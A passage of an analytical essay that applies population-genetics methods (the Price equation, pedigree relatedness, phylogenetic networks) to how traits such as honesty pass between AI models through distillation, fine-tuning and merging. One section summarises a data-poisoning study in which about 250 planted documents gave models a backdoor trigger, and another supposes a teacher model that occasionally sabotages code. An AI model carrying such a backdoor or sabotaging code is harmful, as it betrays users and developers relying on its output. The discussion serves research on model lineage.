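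*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced datasets for reinforcement learning back to five core sources, working by hand from limited documentation. It found that later datasets had reused much of two of those sources without acknowledgment. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) automated the search. Starting from 83 popular datasets, it used AI agents to infer from papers and documentation how one dataset came from another. This is much faster, but the agents will tend to miss sources that nobody documented.

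*Model Maps* (2026) traces such links for whole models. It found that the open language model OLMo 3 was trained on text from its predecessor, OLMo 2. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of the Llama licence, but possible licence violations remained several steps further back in the model's ancestry. The same source can reach a model through several datasets, so adding up the sources of each dataset may count it more than once.

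The number of parents depends on which contributions an analyst counts. A model trained on Llama-Nemotron could have nine parents, ten if the analyst includes QwQ-32B, or many more if the analyst also includes the models that wrote older data. Nobody could list all the parents of a model trained on the web.

### Where to put the unlabelled remainder

Suppose model U replaces Z in this year's population with the same honesty score of 0.60, so the mean still falls by 0.05. U's developer trained it from scratch, with 40 per cent of the training tokens coming from A's answers and the rest from web text written by people and unidentified models. If token shares are used as parentage shares, U's column has 0.4 for A and 0.6 still to be assigned.

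One option is to add the web text to the table as a single pooled parent. This parent needs an honesty score, which the developer might estimate by fine-tuning a reference model on a sample of the text and giving that model the usual test. Suppose the result is 0.50. The pool was not in last year's population, so its old share, q, is zero, and calculating its relative fitness would require dividing by zero. Writing the Price equation as sums, Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z), avoids this. The new shares are 0.30 for A, 0.167 for B, 0.333 for C and 0.20 for the pool. The parents' scores, weighted by these shares, average 0.57, so selection is −0.03 and transmission is −0.02.

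An analyst who thinks last year's models wrote the pool could instead split the 0.6 equally among them. With three models, each gets 0.2, and with a thousand, each would get 0.0006. In the example, the parents' average becomes 0.59, so selection is −0.01 and transmission is −0.04. An equal split gives the pool last year's mean score, here 0.60, whatever the text is like. If the text is less honest than that, the shortfall looks like a loss in training.

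The split could also be proportional to the amount of text each model wrote. If C wrote 70 per cent of the pool, B 20 per cent and A 10 per cent, the pool's score is 0.42 and selection is −0.046. But this would require estimating those amounts, and the table doesn't include the people who wrote the rest of the web.

Biologists face a similar problem when migrants enter a population, and they can treat the migrants' origin as an outside source with its own average. One model in three got 0.6 of its ancestry from outside, so the outside share of this year's ancestry is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The recorded parents average 0.5875, so selection among them contributes 0.8 × (0.5875 − 0.60) = −0.01. The outside source averages 0.50, so it contributes 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.60) = −0.02. Transmission contributes another −0.02.

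| Treatment of the web text | Selection | Outside source | Transmission | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled parent, score 0.50 | −0.03 | none | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Equal shares to A, B and C | −0.01 | none | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Outside source, score 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The web text lowers the mean by 0.02 relative to last year's average. A pooled parent puts that loss in the selection term and an equal split puts it in the transmission term. The outside-source version seems the best of the three for a study of values, because it keeps the loss apart from developers' choice of ancestors and from what training did. It is also the natural treatment of human writing, since people were never members of the population of models. (W, the newcomer with an empty column, is the extreme case in which everything came from outside.)

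Calling the source "outside" is only a convention when the text is machine-written. If C wrote most of the pool, part of the −0.02 really comes from C having many descendants. Simple migration models assume a constant source, but the web changes as models write more of it. The analyst should therefore separate human from machine text where possible and re-estimate the pool's score each year. An error of 0.1 in that score moves 0.02 between the outside-source and transmission terms.

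If nobody can estimate the pool's score, the analyst can leave the 0.6 out of the table and use the three-term equation. Selection is then −0.0125, transmission −0.05 and the third term +0.0125. The total is right, but the transmission term compares U with A alone and counts U's whole shortfall of 0.30 as a loss. Even a rough estimate of the pool's score would be better.

### Does the share of tokens measure influence?

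The calculations for U treat 40 per cent of the tokens as 40 per cent of the ancestry, but a model's influence can differ widely from its token share. Xu and colleagues had the smaller Apertus model, which has eight billion parameters, write 12 answers to each prompt, and a Qwen model picked the best and worst for training. This stage raised the Apertus model's score for following the project's charter, its published statement of principles, by 22.5 points, even though Qwen judged only helpfulness. A table based on who wrote the training answers would attribute none of that change to Qwen.

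A small amount of text can also have a disproportionate influence on a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The number of documents also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

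If U had picked up such a behaviour from 250 documents by one author, that author should get nearly all the credit for it, however small the documents' share of the tokens. This applies to values only within limits. A hundred documents were not enough, and in a related experiment further training on clean text weakened the behaviour. More importantly, ordinary training text contains nothing that contradicts a made-up response to a made-up phrase. Examples of both honesty and dishonesty occur throughout the web and train a model towards different behaviour, so their proportions probably matter more.

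*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about whether variety survives when models learn from other models' outputs. In Gilestro's simplest model, each generation trains on n samples from its parent and m samples of real data, and reproduces the frequencies in that mixture exactly. He measures diversity, H, as the chance that two samples drawn from a model differ. H* is the same measure for the real data.

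His formula for the long-run diversity follows from asking where two samples from a child came from. Write N for n + m, the size of the training set. With probability 1/N, both samples copy the same training sample and cannot differ. With probability n(n − 1)/N², they copy two different samples from the parent, which differ with probability H. In the remaining cases at least one of the two is real. In the long run, the parent's expected frequencies match those of the real data, so these pairs differ with probability H*. Putting the cases together gives:

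H = [n(n − 1)/N²] H + [m(2n + m − 1)/N²] H*

Solving for H gives Gilestro's result:

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. With one real sample in each generation, the models retain about two thirds of the variety in the real data. With ten, they retain 95.1 per cent when n is 200 and 95.2 per cent when n is two million.

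The formula describes variety, but a population study usually starts from an average, which still depends on the fraction of real samples. Suppose samples from the parent average 0.4 on some trait and real samples average 0.8. Adding ten real samples to 200 from the parent gives the child an expected average of 0.419, while adding ten to two million gives 0.400002. Gilestro's result therefore doesn't rule out using volume shares for average honesty, but it shows that they can't be used to predict whether an uncommon behaviour will survive.

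Survival also depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in one real sample in ten thousand, a batch of ten thousand has only a 63 per cent chance of containing it. The real data must also cover the behaviour's subject. In a simulation with ten topics, drawing all the real samples from one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten kept 7 per cent.

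Real networks copy less exactly than the simple model does. Gilestro repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own drawings of handwritten digits. The drawings began with 30 kinds, and after fifteen generations only one was left. Adding about 10 per cent real images in each generation kept all 30, while the simple model had needed about 5 per cent to keep 95 per cent of its diversity.

Gilestro's result and the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues both indicate that the number of copies can matter more than their proportion. Gilestro treats them as the same rule, but the connection seems looser than that. His curve rises smoothly from the first real sample, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed and 250 worked. His model also only copies frequencies, while a neural network has to learn a behaviour from examples. For a parentage table, the safest conclusion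 is that token shares are a reasonable first guess for common traits, but a small source may be mostly responsible for a rare one.

### When unrelated models give the same answers

Models trained on overlapping pools may come to resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. The average similarity between pairs of different models was 71 to 82 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used some of the same phrases when asked to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but say the causes are unclear.

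Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that some similarity between answers to the same request is unavoidable because they share a subject and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang's team had used as a sign of convergence. But the same-request pairs in the Jiang paper passed that level two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang's team collected no human answers for comparison.

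Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted identical one-word answers rather than measuring similarity of meaning. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees. When he asked for any word at all, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where he could compare them. Word frequency doesn't explain this. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the most common answer to a question would have made up 12 per cent of the total on average, but he found 63 per cent.

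In three open training pipelines, models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Developers often use synthetic data at that stage, so the result fits the idea that models grow alike by learning from one another's outputs, but doesn't establish it. Parikh cites Fortier and others, who argue that fine-tuning mostly amplifies an existing tendency.

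Common answers are therefore poor evidence of descent. Suppose one model answers "oak", as 95 per cent of unrelated models would. Even if relatives always gave the same answer, a second model's "oak" would multiply the odds that the two are related by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A shared answer that just 1 per cent of unrelated models give could multiply the odds by 100. Parikh found that models from the same family share specific rare answers more often than expected, although he couldn't distinguish any single pair with eight answers per question. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses one-word answers to identify individual models in a collection of 94, so models that agree on most answers may still differ enough to tell apart.

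Nobody has shown that honesty converges in this way, but if it did, the two terms of the Price equation would not show it. Suppose X, Y and Z all scored 0.55 this year because every developer trained towards the same raters' preferences. With half shares for Z, X has gained 0.25 on its parent, Y has lost 0.20 and Z has lost 0.05. Selection is −0.05 and transmission is zero, exactly as when the three models scored 0.35, 0.70 and 0.60. The difference shows up only in the individual changes, where X, descended from the least honest model, gained most and Y, descended from the most honest pair, lost most. An analyst who looked only at the two terms would advise developers to build on A, although every new model would have scored 0.55 whatever its parents.

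## Fractional parentage in sexual reproduction and over many generations

In sexual species, biologists assign each parent a share of one half based on how bodies make eggs and sperm, without measuring any traits. A person carries two copies of every gene on the autosomes, the chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes, but an egg or sperm carries only one. *Two molecular measures of relatedness based on haplotype sharing* describes meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, as splitting each parent's genome into two gametes of equal size. The child receives one gamete from each parent.

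The one-half share counts gene copies and doesn't measure resemblance. A daughter with her father's height and temperament still gets half of her autosomal genes from her mother. The one-half share also doesn't hold for the whole genome. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, which comes only from the mother, so her share of that DNA is 1.

AI has no counterpart of meiosis to fix each parent's share at one half. But the arithmetic that geneticists built on that half carries over, because most of it also works with other numbers.

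### Relatedness with unequal shares

Animal breeders calculate how closely related their animals are with a rule that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, and that Charles Henderson later developed in matrix form. In the version that *Inbreeding in the genomics era* gives, an animal's relatedness to a younger animal is the average of its relatedness to the younger one's two parents:

A_ij = (A_is + A_id)/2

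Here i is the older animal, j is the younger one, and s and d are j's sire and dam. The calculation begins with founders, which have a relatedness of 1 to themselves and 0 to one another, and works forward through the pedigree. It gives ½ for a parent and child and ¼ for half-siblings.

With unequal shares, or more than two parents, the plain average becomes a weighted one:

A_ij = Σₖ p_jk A_ik

The share of parent k in model j, p_jk, comes from the parentage table. If A, B and C from the worked example are unrelated founders, then X, a fine-tune of C, has a relatedness of 1 to C and 0 to A and B. Y, the equal merge of A and B, has a relatedness of ½ to each. If Z is half A and half C, its relatedness to Y is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, the same as for half-siblings. If A's share of Z is s instead, Z's relatedness to Y is s/2, so uncertainty about Z's parentage makes its relatedness to other models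 uncertain too.

Breeders already use shares other than one half. For honeybees, *Accuracy of the unified approach in maternally influenced traits* uses 0.367 on the father's side because a queen mates with many drones. *AGHmatrix*, a program that builds relationship tables, accepts pedigrees with some parentage undetermined.

A model's relatedness to itself needs more care, because here merges differ from animals. *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees* gives Henderson's equation for an animal's breeding value, which is the sum of its genes' average effects on a trait:

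a_j = ½a_s + ½a_d + δ_j

The last term, δ, is the luck of meiosis, meaning which copy of each gene the parents happened to pass on. For all the animals together, the equation is a = Pa + d, where P holds the parents' shares and d holds the δ terms. Solving for a gives (I − P)⁻¹d, so the relationship matrix is:

A = (I − P)⁻¹ D ((I − P)⁻¹)ᵀ

D contains the variances of the δ terms, and the derivation also holds when the shares in P are not ½. A child of unrelated parents has a relatedness to itself of 1, half from averaging the parents and half from δ. A merge has no δ, because running the same recipe twice gives identical weights (except with methods like DARE that drop changes at random), so Y's relatedness to itself is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

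### Blending and particulate inheritance

That ½ means that averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance. Suppose a trait has variance σ² in a large population and each new model scores exactly the average of N unrelated parents. The sum of N independent scores has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

variance among the merges = Nσ²/N² = σ²/N

When the parents' shares are unequal, the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared shares, so a merge with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 keeps 58 per cent of the variance.

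If every model in each generation were an equal merge of two unrelated ones, ten generations would leave 1/1024 of the original variance. The average score would not change, but selection would have little variation to act on. The selection term is a covariance, so it can't exceed the standard deviation of relative fitness times the standard deviation of the trait. If honesty scores started with a standard deviation of 0.2, and relative fitness had a standard deviation of 1, developers could raise average honesty by at most 0.2 in the first generation. After ten rounds of merging, they could raise it by at most about 0.006 in a generation.

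In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this kind of reasoning against Darwin. Many naturalists then believed in blending inheritance, in which offspring are an average of their parents. Jenkin argued that if one animal was born with a useful new trait, its children would have half the advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and so on until nothing remained for selection to favour.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* recounts two answers. The better-known one is Mendel's particulate inheritance, in which a parent passes on an allele (one version of a gene) whole or not at all. A great-grandchild has a one-in-eight chance of inheriting the entire variant, whereas under blending it would certainly inherit an eighth of the advantage. The average advantage is the same, but under particulate inheritance some descendants have all of it, so selection can favour them.

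The second answer, which Gilestro credits to Bulmer (2004), is that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if mutation keeps producing new variants. Suppose blending halves the existing variance in each generation and mutation adds an amount v. The variance V then settles at 2v, the solution of V = V/2 + v, and selection can keep acting on it. For AI models, fine-tuning between merges could supply the new variation.

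Weight averaging is a form of blending, because it shrinks a change found in only one of N parents to 1/N of its size. Traits that depend on those weights don't always blend, as the merges of refusing and grading models showed. Gilestro argues that the unit of inheritance in models is a convention, which is a way of answering a class of questions. Two conventions for the same questions, such as replying "yes" or "no" and replying "1" or "2", are like alternative alleles of one gene, and a model can carry only one of them. Honesty could be inherited as a convention or by blending. A firm policy of admitting mistakes looks like a convention, while a tendency to admit six mistakes in ten could blend with a tendency to admit four.

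Gilestro also has a proposition about rare items, such as uncommon facts or habits. Each of N parents has some chance of holding the item. A child trains on n samples, drawn either from one parent picked at random or from the average of all the parents' output distributions. The item's expected frequency in those samples is the same either way. Its chance of survival is also the same, provided that a parent holding the item would rarely supply more than one copy. Averaging over N parents makes the item N times as likely to be in the mixture but only 1/N as frequent there, and the two effects cancel.

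For example, suppose one parent in ten holds an item and the child trains on 1,000 samples.

| Item's frequency in the parent that holds it | Chance of survival, one random parent | Chance of survival, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% |

The second row shows one limit of the proposition. When the item is common enough to supply several copies, averaging is much safer than relying on one random parent. An operator that keeps each item at the frequency it has in the strongest parent does better still, and in Gilestro's simulations every extra parent helped. But this operator requires a way to check which parent is right.

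The other limit is that the proposition concerns averages of outputs. It fits a student that trains on its teachers' averaged probabilities, and applies to merged weights only by analogy. The same arithmetic applies to harmful habits. If one teacher in ten very occasionally sabotages code, the student has about the same chance of being trained on an example of sabotage whether all ten teachers are averaged or one is picked at random.

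### Multiplying parentage tables

A grandparent's share of a model is its share of each parent multiplied by that parent's share of the model, summed over all the parents. This is matrix multiplication, so a two-generation parentage table is the product of two one-generation tables. If every column of both tables sums to one, so does every column of the product.

Suppose a developer makes T, an equal merge of Y and Z, in the third year of the worked example. Y is half A and half B, and if we use half shares, Z is half A and half C. A's share of T is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5, while B and C have 0.25 each. Ignoring anything that training added, T's relatedness to itself is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. It would be 0.25 with four unrelated grandparents, but T keeps more variance because A is a grandparent twice.

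Two other models join T in the third year, a fine-tune of Y and a fine-tune of Z, and nobody builds on X.

| | T | Fine-tune of Y | Fine-tune of Z | Total after two years | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

After one year, C looks like the most successful ancestor. A year later its total has halved, because the only model that descended entirely from C left no descendants.

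Now suppose the third-year models have exactly the scores predicted from their parents, which are 0.65 for T, 0.70 for the fine-tune of Y and 0.60 for the fine-tune of Z. The mean honesty score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and then rises to 0.65. The selection term is −0.05 in the first year and +0.10 in the second, and the transmission term is zero in both. Over both years, selection totals +0.05 and transmission totals zero.

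If the analyst instead compares the third-year models directly with A, B and C, selection is (1.35 + 0.45 + 0.225)/3 − 0.60 = +0.075 and transmission is −0.025. The total is still +0.05. The two selection figures differ because Y scored 0.05 less than its own parents predicted and X scored 0.05 more. In the second year, the one-year calculation uses the scores that Y and X actually had. The two-year calculation uses only the scores of A, B and C. In general:

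two-year selection = sum of the one-year selection terms − Cov(c, g)

For each model in the middle generation, c is its relative contribution to the next generation and g is its score minus the weighted average of its parents' scores. Here the covariance of c and g is −0.025, because developers built on Y, which scored lower on honesty than its parents' average, and not on X, which scored higher.

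A simpler case shows how far the two calculations can diverge. One model scores 0.5, and its two fine-tunes score 0.4 and 0.6. In the second year, everyone builds on the better fine-tune without changing its score. The one-year calculation gives a selection term of +0.1 for that year. The two-year calculation counts the whole +0.1 as transmission, because there is only one ancestor and so no selection among ancestors. Both are correct, but the first measures selection among the fine-tunes and the second measures selection among the models two years earlier. If developers tend to build on the models that training improved, longer gaps between surveys will cause more of the change to be counted as transmission and less as selection. Comparisons between populations should therefore use the same interval.

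### How soon everyone shares the same ancestors

Multiplying many tables together shows how quickly ancestors become shared when everyone has two parents. Chang (1999), in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, studied a population of constant size n in which each individual's parents are chosen at random from the previous generation. The most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived about log₂ n generations ago. About 1.77 log₂ n generations ago, everyone who has any living descendants was an ancestor of the whole present population. For a million people, those times are about 20 and 35 generations. If each individual had only one parent, the most recent common ancestor would have lived about 2n generations ago on average, or two million generations for the same population.

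*Statistical properties of genealogical trees* (Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette, 1999) calculates what fraction of a distant generation has living descendants. In its model, the number of children per person follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. Let S be the fraction of the distant generation with no living descendants. A person with k children is in that group only if all k children's lines die out, which has probability Sᵏ. Averaging over the number of children gives S = e^(2S − 2), whose relevant solution is about 0.20. The other 80 per cent are ancestors of everyone in the present generation. The paper also examines the real pedigree of the English king Edward III, in which some ancestors appear as many as six times.

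*On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, by the same three researchers, gives each ancestor a weight. An individual starts with a weight of 1, and each person in the tree passes half their weight to each parent. When two lines reach the same ancestor, their weights are added. An ancestor's weight is the chance of reaching them by starting from the individual and picking a parent at random in each generation. This is the same calculation as multiplying parentage tables, and the paper extends it to parents who contribute unequal fractions.

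They found that two people's ancestors change from almost entirely different to almost identical, in both membership and weight, within about 14 generations. That interval does not depend on population size. If a parentage table spans enough generations, its columns are therefore nearly identical. The distant ancestors predict the same honesty score for every living model, so they can't explain why one model is more honest than another. Any differences must come from changes since then. The rows still differ, because some ancestors have much larger weights than others, so the selection term need not be zero.

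Derrida and colleagues also considered an imaginary species with more than two parents per child. By their formula, a population of a million reaches the halfway point in this change after about 19 generations with two parents per child, and after between five and six with twelve. Real AI models would mix more slowly than a population of twelve-parent merges. Most public models are fine-tunes with one parent, and developers can't average the weights of models with different architectures. Distillation and shared training text can connect models with different architectures, but developers don't choose teachers at random from all existing models.

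### Ancestors who leave no genes

A person can be an ancestor of everyone in a later generation without having passed DNA to any of them. *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (2008) gives an example with four individuals per generation, in which all of the most recent common ancestor's genes have disappeared. *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations* (Gravel and Steel, 2014) calls such ancestors "super-ghosts" and proves that large populations almost certainly have some.

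They compare the number of family lines with the number of pieces of DNA. The number of lines leading back from an egg or sperm doubles each generation. The DNA arrives in blocks, and the expected number of blocks rises much more slowly, by one for each unit of genome length per generation. For the 36 chromosomes of unit length that they simulated, the expected number after ten generations is 10 × 36 + 36 = 396, while there are 1,024 lines, so most of the lines must have contributed nothing. An ancestor became a super-ghost if their only descendant after ten generations got none of their DNA and that descendant's line later spread through the population.

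Super-ghosts were rare in the simulations. The first appeared after 12 generations in a population of 20 and after 21 generations in a population of 4,000. In large populations, about 0.5 per cent of individuals were super-ghosts after 100 generations.

Barton and Etheridge (2011), in *The relation between reproductive value and genetic contribution*, define an individual's reproductive value as the expected number of copies of each of its genes in the distant future, given its family tree. In their simplest model, this number settles within about ten generations, whatever the population size. A gene's chance of surviving is proportional to the reproductive value of the individual that carries it. But after a few tens of generations, the number of copies of a surviving gene has the same distribution whichever individual it came from.

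Reproductive values also stabilize in wild populations. *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations* tracked song sparrows on the island of Mandarte. By 12 to 13 years after hatching, birds' expected contributions correlated above 0.95 with their contributions after 20 years. For AI models, C's drop from first place to joint last shows why counting immediate descendants may be premature.

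If each merge averaged the weights of two parents equally, a model would still carry about a thousandth of an ancestor's changes after ten generations along a single line of descent. But a model can have ghost ancestors, whose changes have been lost entirely, when the merging method discards some of the parents' changes, as TIES does, or takes each layer from a single parent.

### Repeated merging in language models

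Gilestro ran one of the few experiments that follow merged models over several generations. He started three lineages from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base. In each of six generations, he took the parent's adapter in every lineage and trained it further on one new skill, such as reading comprehension or resolving pronouns, using 300 new examples and 150 from skills the lineage had already learned. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. When merging two models, Gilestro used an even or 30:70 mix, whichever scored best on validation questions. He repeated each version with three random seeds and measured accuracy over all six skills.

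| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through the second generation, then stop | 0.793 |

Lineages that always merged with one another kept pace for three generations, and then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Gilestro never removed a lineage for scoring badly, so if all the merges were even, every model would have the same total parentage, the selection term would be zero, and the collapse would be entirely a transmission loss. The pedigree would show no sign of this beforehand. If each of three lineages always merged evenly with the next in a fixed cycle, each original lineage would have a share of between 0.25 and 0.375 in every model after three generations, so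 the ancestry would look well mixed just before accuracy collapsed.

Merging with an ancestor did better than merging with a contemporary in every seed, which Gilestro attributes to shared conventions. The ancestor lacks the newest skills but has learned no conflicting conventions. Two of the skills required different answer formats, but this conflict can't explain when the collapse began. When he moved those skills to the last two generations, the collapse still began in the fourth, before either had been introduced. The cause of the timing is unclear because the adapters' age and the number of skills they held rose together.

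The experiment is small, with one base model and no test of values. Merging also had little chance to help, since every lineage eventually learned every skill. Removing the worst lineage in each generation did not change the result much, with never merging reaching 0.804 and merging only when it helped reaching 0.793.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, studied a milder failure, in which merging stops improving the models. They define the kinship of two models as the similarity between their weight changes from a common base, usually measured as a correlation. This counterpart of relatedness can be calculated without a pedigree. They started with three fine-tunes of a Mistral model, repeatedly merged the best-scoring models, and tested them on mathematics, common-sense reasoning and TruthfulQA. The best average score reached 68.72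 in the second generation and then stopped rising. When they also merged the best model with a less closely related one, the best average reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

Hu and colleagues compare the stall to inbreeding. The variance calculation suggests that it might happen because repeated averaging leaves the models with fewer differences to combine. But the evidence for kinship as a guide is modest. The improvement was 0.41 points, and merging at random had already reached 68.55. Across a set of public Mistral merges, kinship had a correlation of −0.50 with the gain from merging (p = 0.063) and a stronger correlation of −0.59 with the absolute size of the gain or loss (p = 0.023).

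They also suggest stopping when kinship among the best models exceeds 0.9. Applied to the parents of the 68.72 model, which had a kinship of 0.93, this rule would have prevented the merge with the largest gain in the experiment, 2.16 points over the parents' average.

That kinship of 0.93 is also higher than the 0.71 the pedigree predicts. The reported scores imply that one parent was the fine-tune Open-chat and the other was a merge of Open-chat with another fine-tune. For an even merge of two unrelated models, the relationship rule gives a relatedness of ½ to each parent. Dividing this by the square root of the product of their self-relatedness (1 for the parent and ½ for the merge) gives a correlation of 0.71. The higher measured figure would make sense if Open-chat had moved about two and a half times as far from the base as the other fine-tune. Relatedness from a pedigree assumes that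 all founders changed by equal amounts, which is often untrue of fine-tunes.

Choosing parents by average performance also selected a model that repeated more falsehoods, which matters for a study of values. The model with the 68.72 average scored 50.94 on TruthfulQA, while a single merge of all three fine-tunes by DARE and TIES averaged 68.05 and scored 59.36.

### Models that stay in use

All the multiplication so far assumes that a model's parents belong to the generation just before it. Derrida and colleagues point out that real generations overlap, so one person can appear in several generations of the same tree. Their model does not allow this. Generations of AI models overlap even more, because weights don't age and a developer can return to them years later.

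In the parentage table, a model still in use is listed as its own parent in the next year's entry, with a share of 1. An analyst can give archived models the same yearly entries, even if nobody uses them. Every parent is then in the previous year's table, and the products can be calculated as before. Gilestro compares merging a model with its own ancestor to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own past.

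Suppose a lineage scored 0.8 for honesty three years ago and scores 0.5 today, and its developer merges the current model equally with the old one. The parents' average is 0.65. If the analyst records only the current model as a parent, a merge that scores 0.65 seems to have gained 0.15 in training. If the analyst also records the archived copy, the 0.15 goes into the selection term, which is more accurate because the developer chose to go back to a more honest ancestor. The archived copy had no share of last year's use, so the analyst needs the version of the Price equation written as sums, as for the pool of web text. Over the three years, both lines lead back to the same old model, which has a share of 1. Selection is then zero and transmission is −0.15, the part of the original loss that the merge did not repair.

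Old models can also distort the selection term without becoming parents. Suppose models in their last year of service account for half of all use and average 0.9 for honesty, while newer models average 0.5. When developers retire the old models, the overall average falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If the newer models and their descendants still average 0.5, the whole fall appears in the Price equation's selection term, as though developers had selected against honesty, even if they retire every model at that age regardless of its honesty.

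Biologists have the same problem with populations of mixed ages, and they weight each age group by its reproductive value. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* gives the rule that an individual's contribution to future ancestry must equal the sum of its offspring's contributions, each multiplied by the individual's genetic share in that offspring. For a model that stays in use, its entry for the next year counts as one of its offspring. If models in their last year almost never become parents, their group has a weight near zero. The weighted average is then 0.5 both before and after the retirement, and the apparent selection against honesty disappears. The unweighted average is still the right measure of what users encounter, which does fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

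## Phylogenetic networks and inheritance probabilities

Biologists seldom have a pedigree for the species they study, so they infer ancestry by comparing the genes of living species, and usually draw it as a tree. A tree cannot show a species that descends from two others, as some plants do. For such cases biologists use a phylogenetic network, an ancestry graph in which a node may have more than one parent.

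A phylogenetic network is usually defined as having two kinds of internal node, as Solís-Lemus (2026) explains in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*. A tree node has one line coming in and two going out, and represents a lineage that splits. A hybrid node has two lines coming in and one going out. Each line into a hybrid node has an inheritance probability, γ (gamma), the chance that a given gene of the hybrid came by that line. *Inference of reticulate evolutionary histories by maximum likelihood* requires the two probabilities at a hybrid node to sum to one, so they can serve as a column of a parentage table. In the worked example, Y is a hybrid node with γ = ½ for A and ½ for B, while C is a tree node because its line leads to both X and Z.

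### How a gene passes through a hybrid

The standard model, the network multispecies coalescent, follows genes backwards in time:

1. Take one copy of a gene from each living species and trace each copy back to the copy it came from.
2. Where a line reaches a hybrid node, send it to one parent with probability γ and to the other with probability 1 − γ. Genes that are far apart in the genome choose independently, as *Advances in Computational Methods for Phylogenetic Networks in the Presence of Hybridization* (2018) explains.
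3. Where two lines enter the same ancestral population, they may meet in a shared ancestral copy. If they don't, both continue further back and may meet in an older population.

Lines can miss each other in this way, which biologists call incomplete lineage sorting, so a gene's tree can disagree with the species' history even without hybrids. Suppose a hybrid H gets each gene from the lineage of species P with probability 0.3 and from that of Q with probability 0.7. If lines always met at the first opportunity, H's copy would be closest to P's for 30 per cent of genes and to Q's for 70 per cent. Now suppose each pair has a 37 per cent chance of missing each other in the first population they share. If they miss, all three lines enter an older population, where any two are equally likely to meet first. H then pairs with P for 0.3 × (1 − ⅔ × 0.37) + 0.7 × ⅓ × 0.37, or 31 per cent of genes,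 and by the same formula with Q for 56 per cent. P pairs with Q for the remaining 12 per cent or so. Without lineage sorting, neither route through the hybrid node would pair P with Q, so the frequency of that pairing helps biologists judge how much of the disagreement comes from lineage sorting.

If biologists sample two copies of a gene from the hybrid, the copies may have come from different parents. *Identifying species network features from gene tree quartets under the coalescent model* (2017) gives a probability of γ² that both came from the first parent, (1 − γ)² that both came from the second, and 2γ(1 − γ) that they came from different ones. With γ = 0.3, these are 9, 49 and 42 per cent. In an earlier version of the model, all copies had to come from the same parent. Solís-Lemus describes a later version with a parameter ρ, which is 0 when the copies are inherited independently and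 1 when they always come from the same parent.

For AI models, ρ should be 1. A merged model is a single file, so any two fine-tunes of it start from identical weights, and each of those weights has the same source in both. A file also has no internal population of varying copies in which lineages could fail to coalesce, so lineage sorting does not apply and only the choice of parent at each hybrid node remains.

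In *Reconstructible Phylogenetic Networks*, Pardi and Scornavacca (2015) describe the results of those choices as the trees that a network displays. Keeping one incoming line at each hybrid node and deleting the other leaves a tree, which is a possible history of one gene. With h hybrid nodes there are 2^h ways to choose, and the probability of each is the product of the γ values along the lines kept. In the third year of the example, Y, Z and T are all hybrids, so there are eight ways to choose, each with probability ⅛ if all the shares are ½. Four of them lead from T back to A, so A's total is ½, the same share that multiplying the parentage tables gave.

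A network with h two-parent hybrid nodes can display fewer than 2^h different trees. For example, drawing a merge of twelve parents with two-parent nodes takes eleven hybrid nodes, which gives 2,048 ways to choose one parent at each node, but a gene in the merge can come from only twelve parents.

Biologists fit a network by looking for the shape and γ values that make the observed genes most probable. In the version that Pardi and Scornavacca describe, the probability of the data D for one stretch of DNA, given a network N, is a sum over the displayed trees T:

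Pr(D | N) = Σ Pr(D | T) Pr(T | N)

Multiplying these probabilities over all the stretches gives the likelihood of the network.

### Networks that only display conflict
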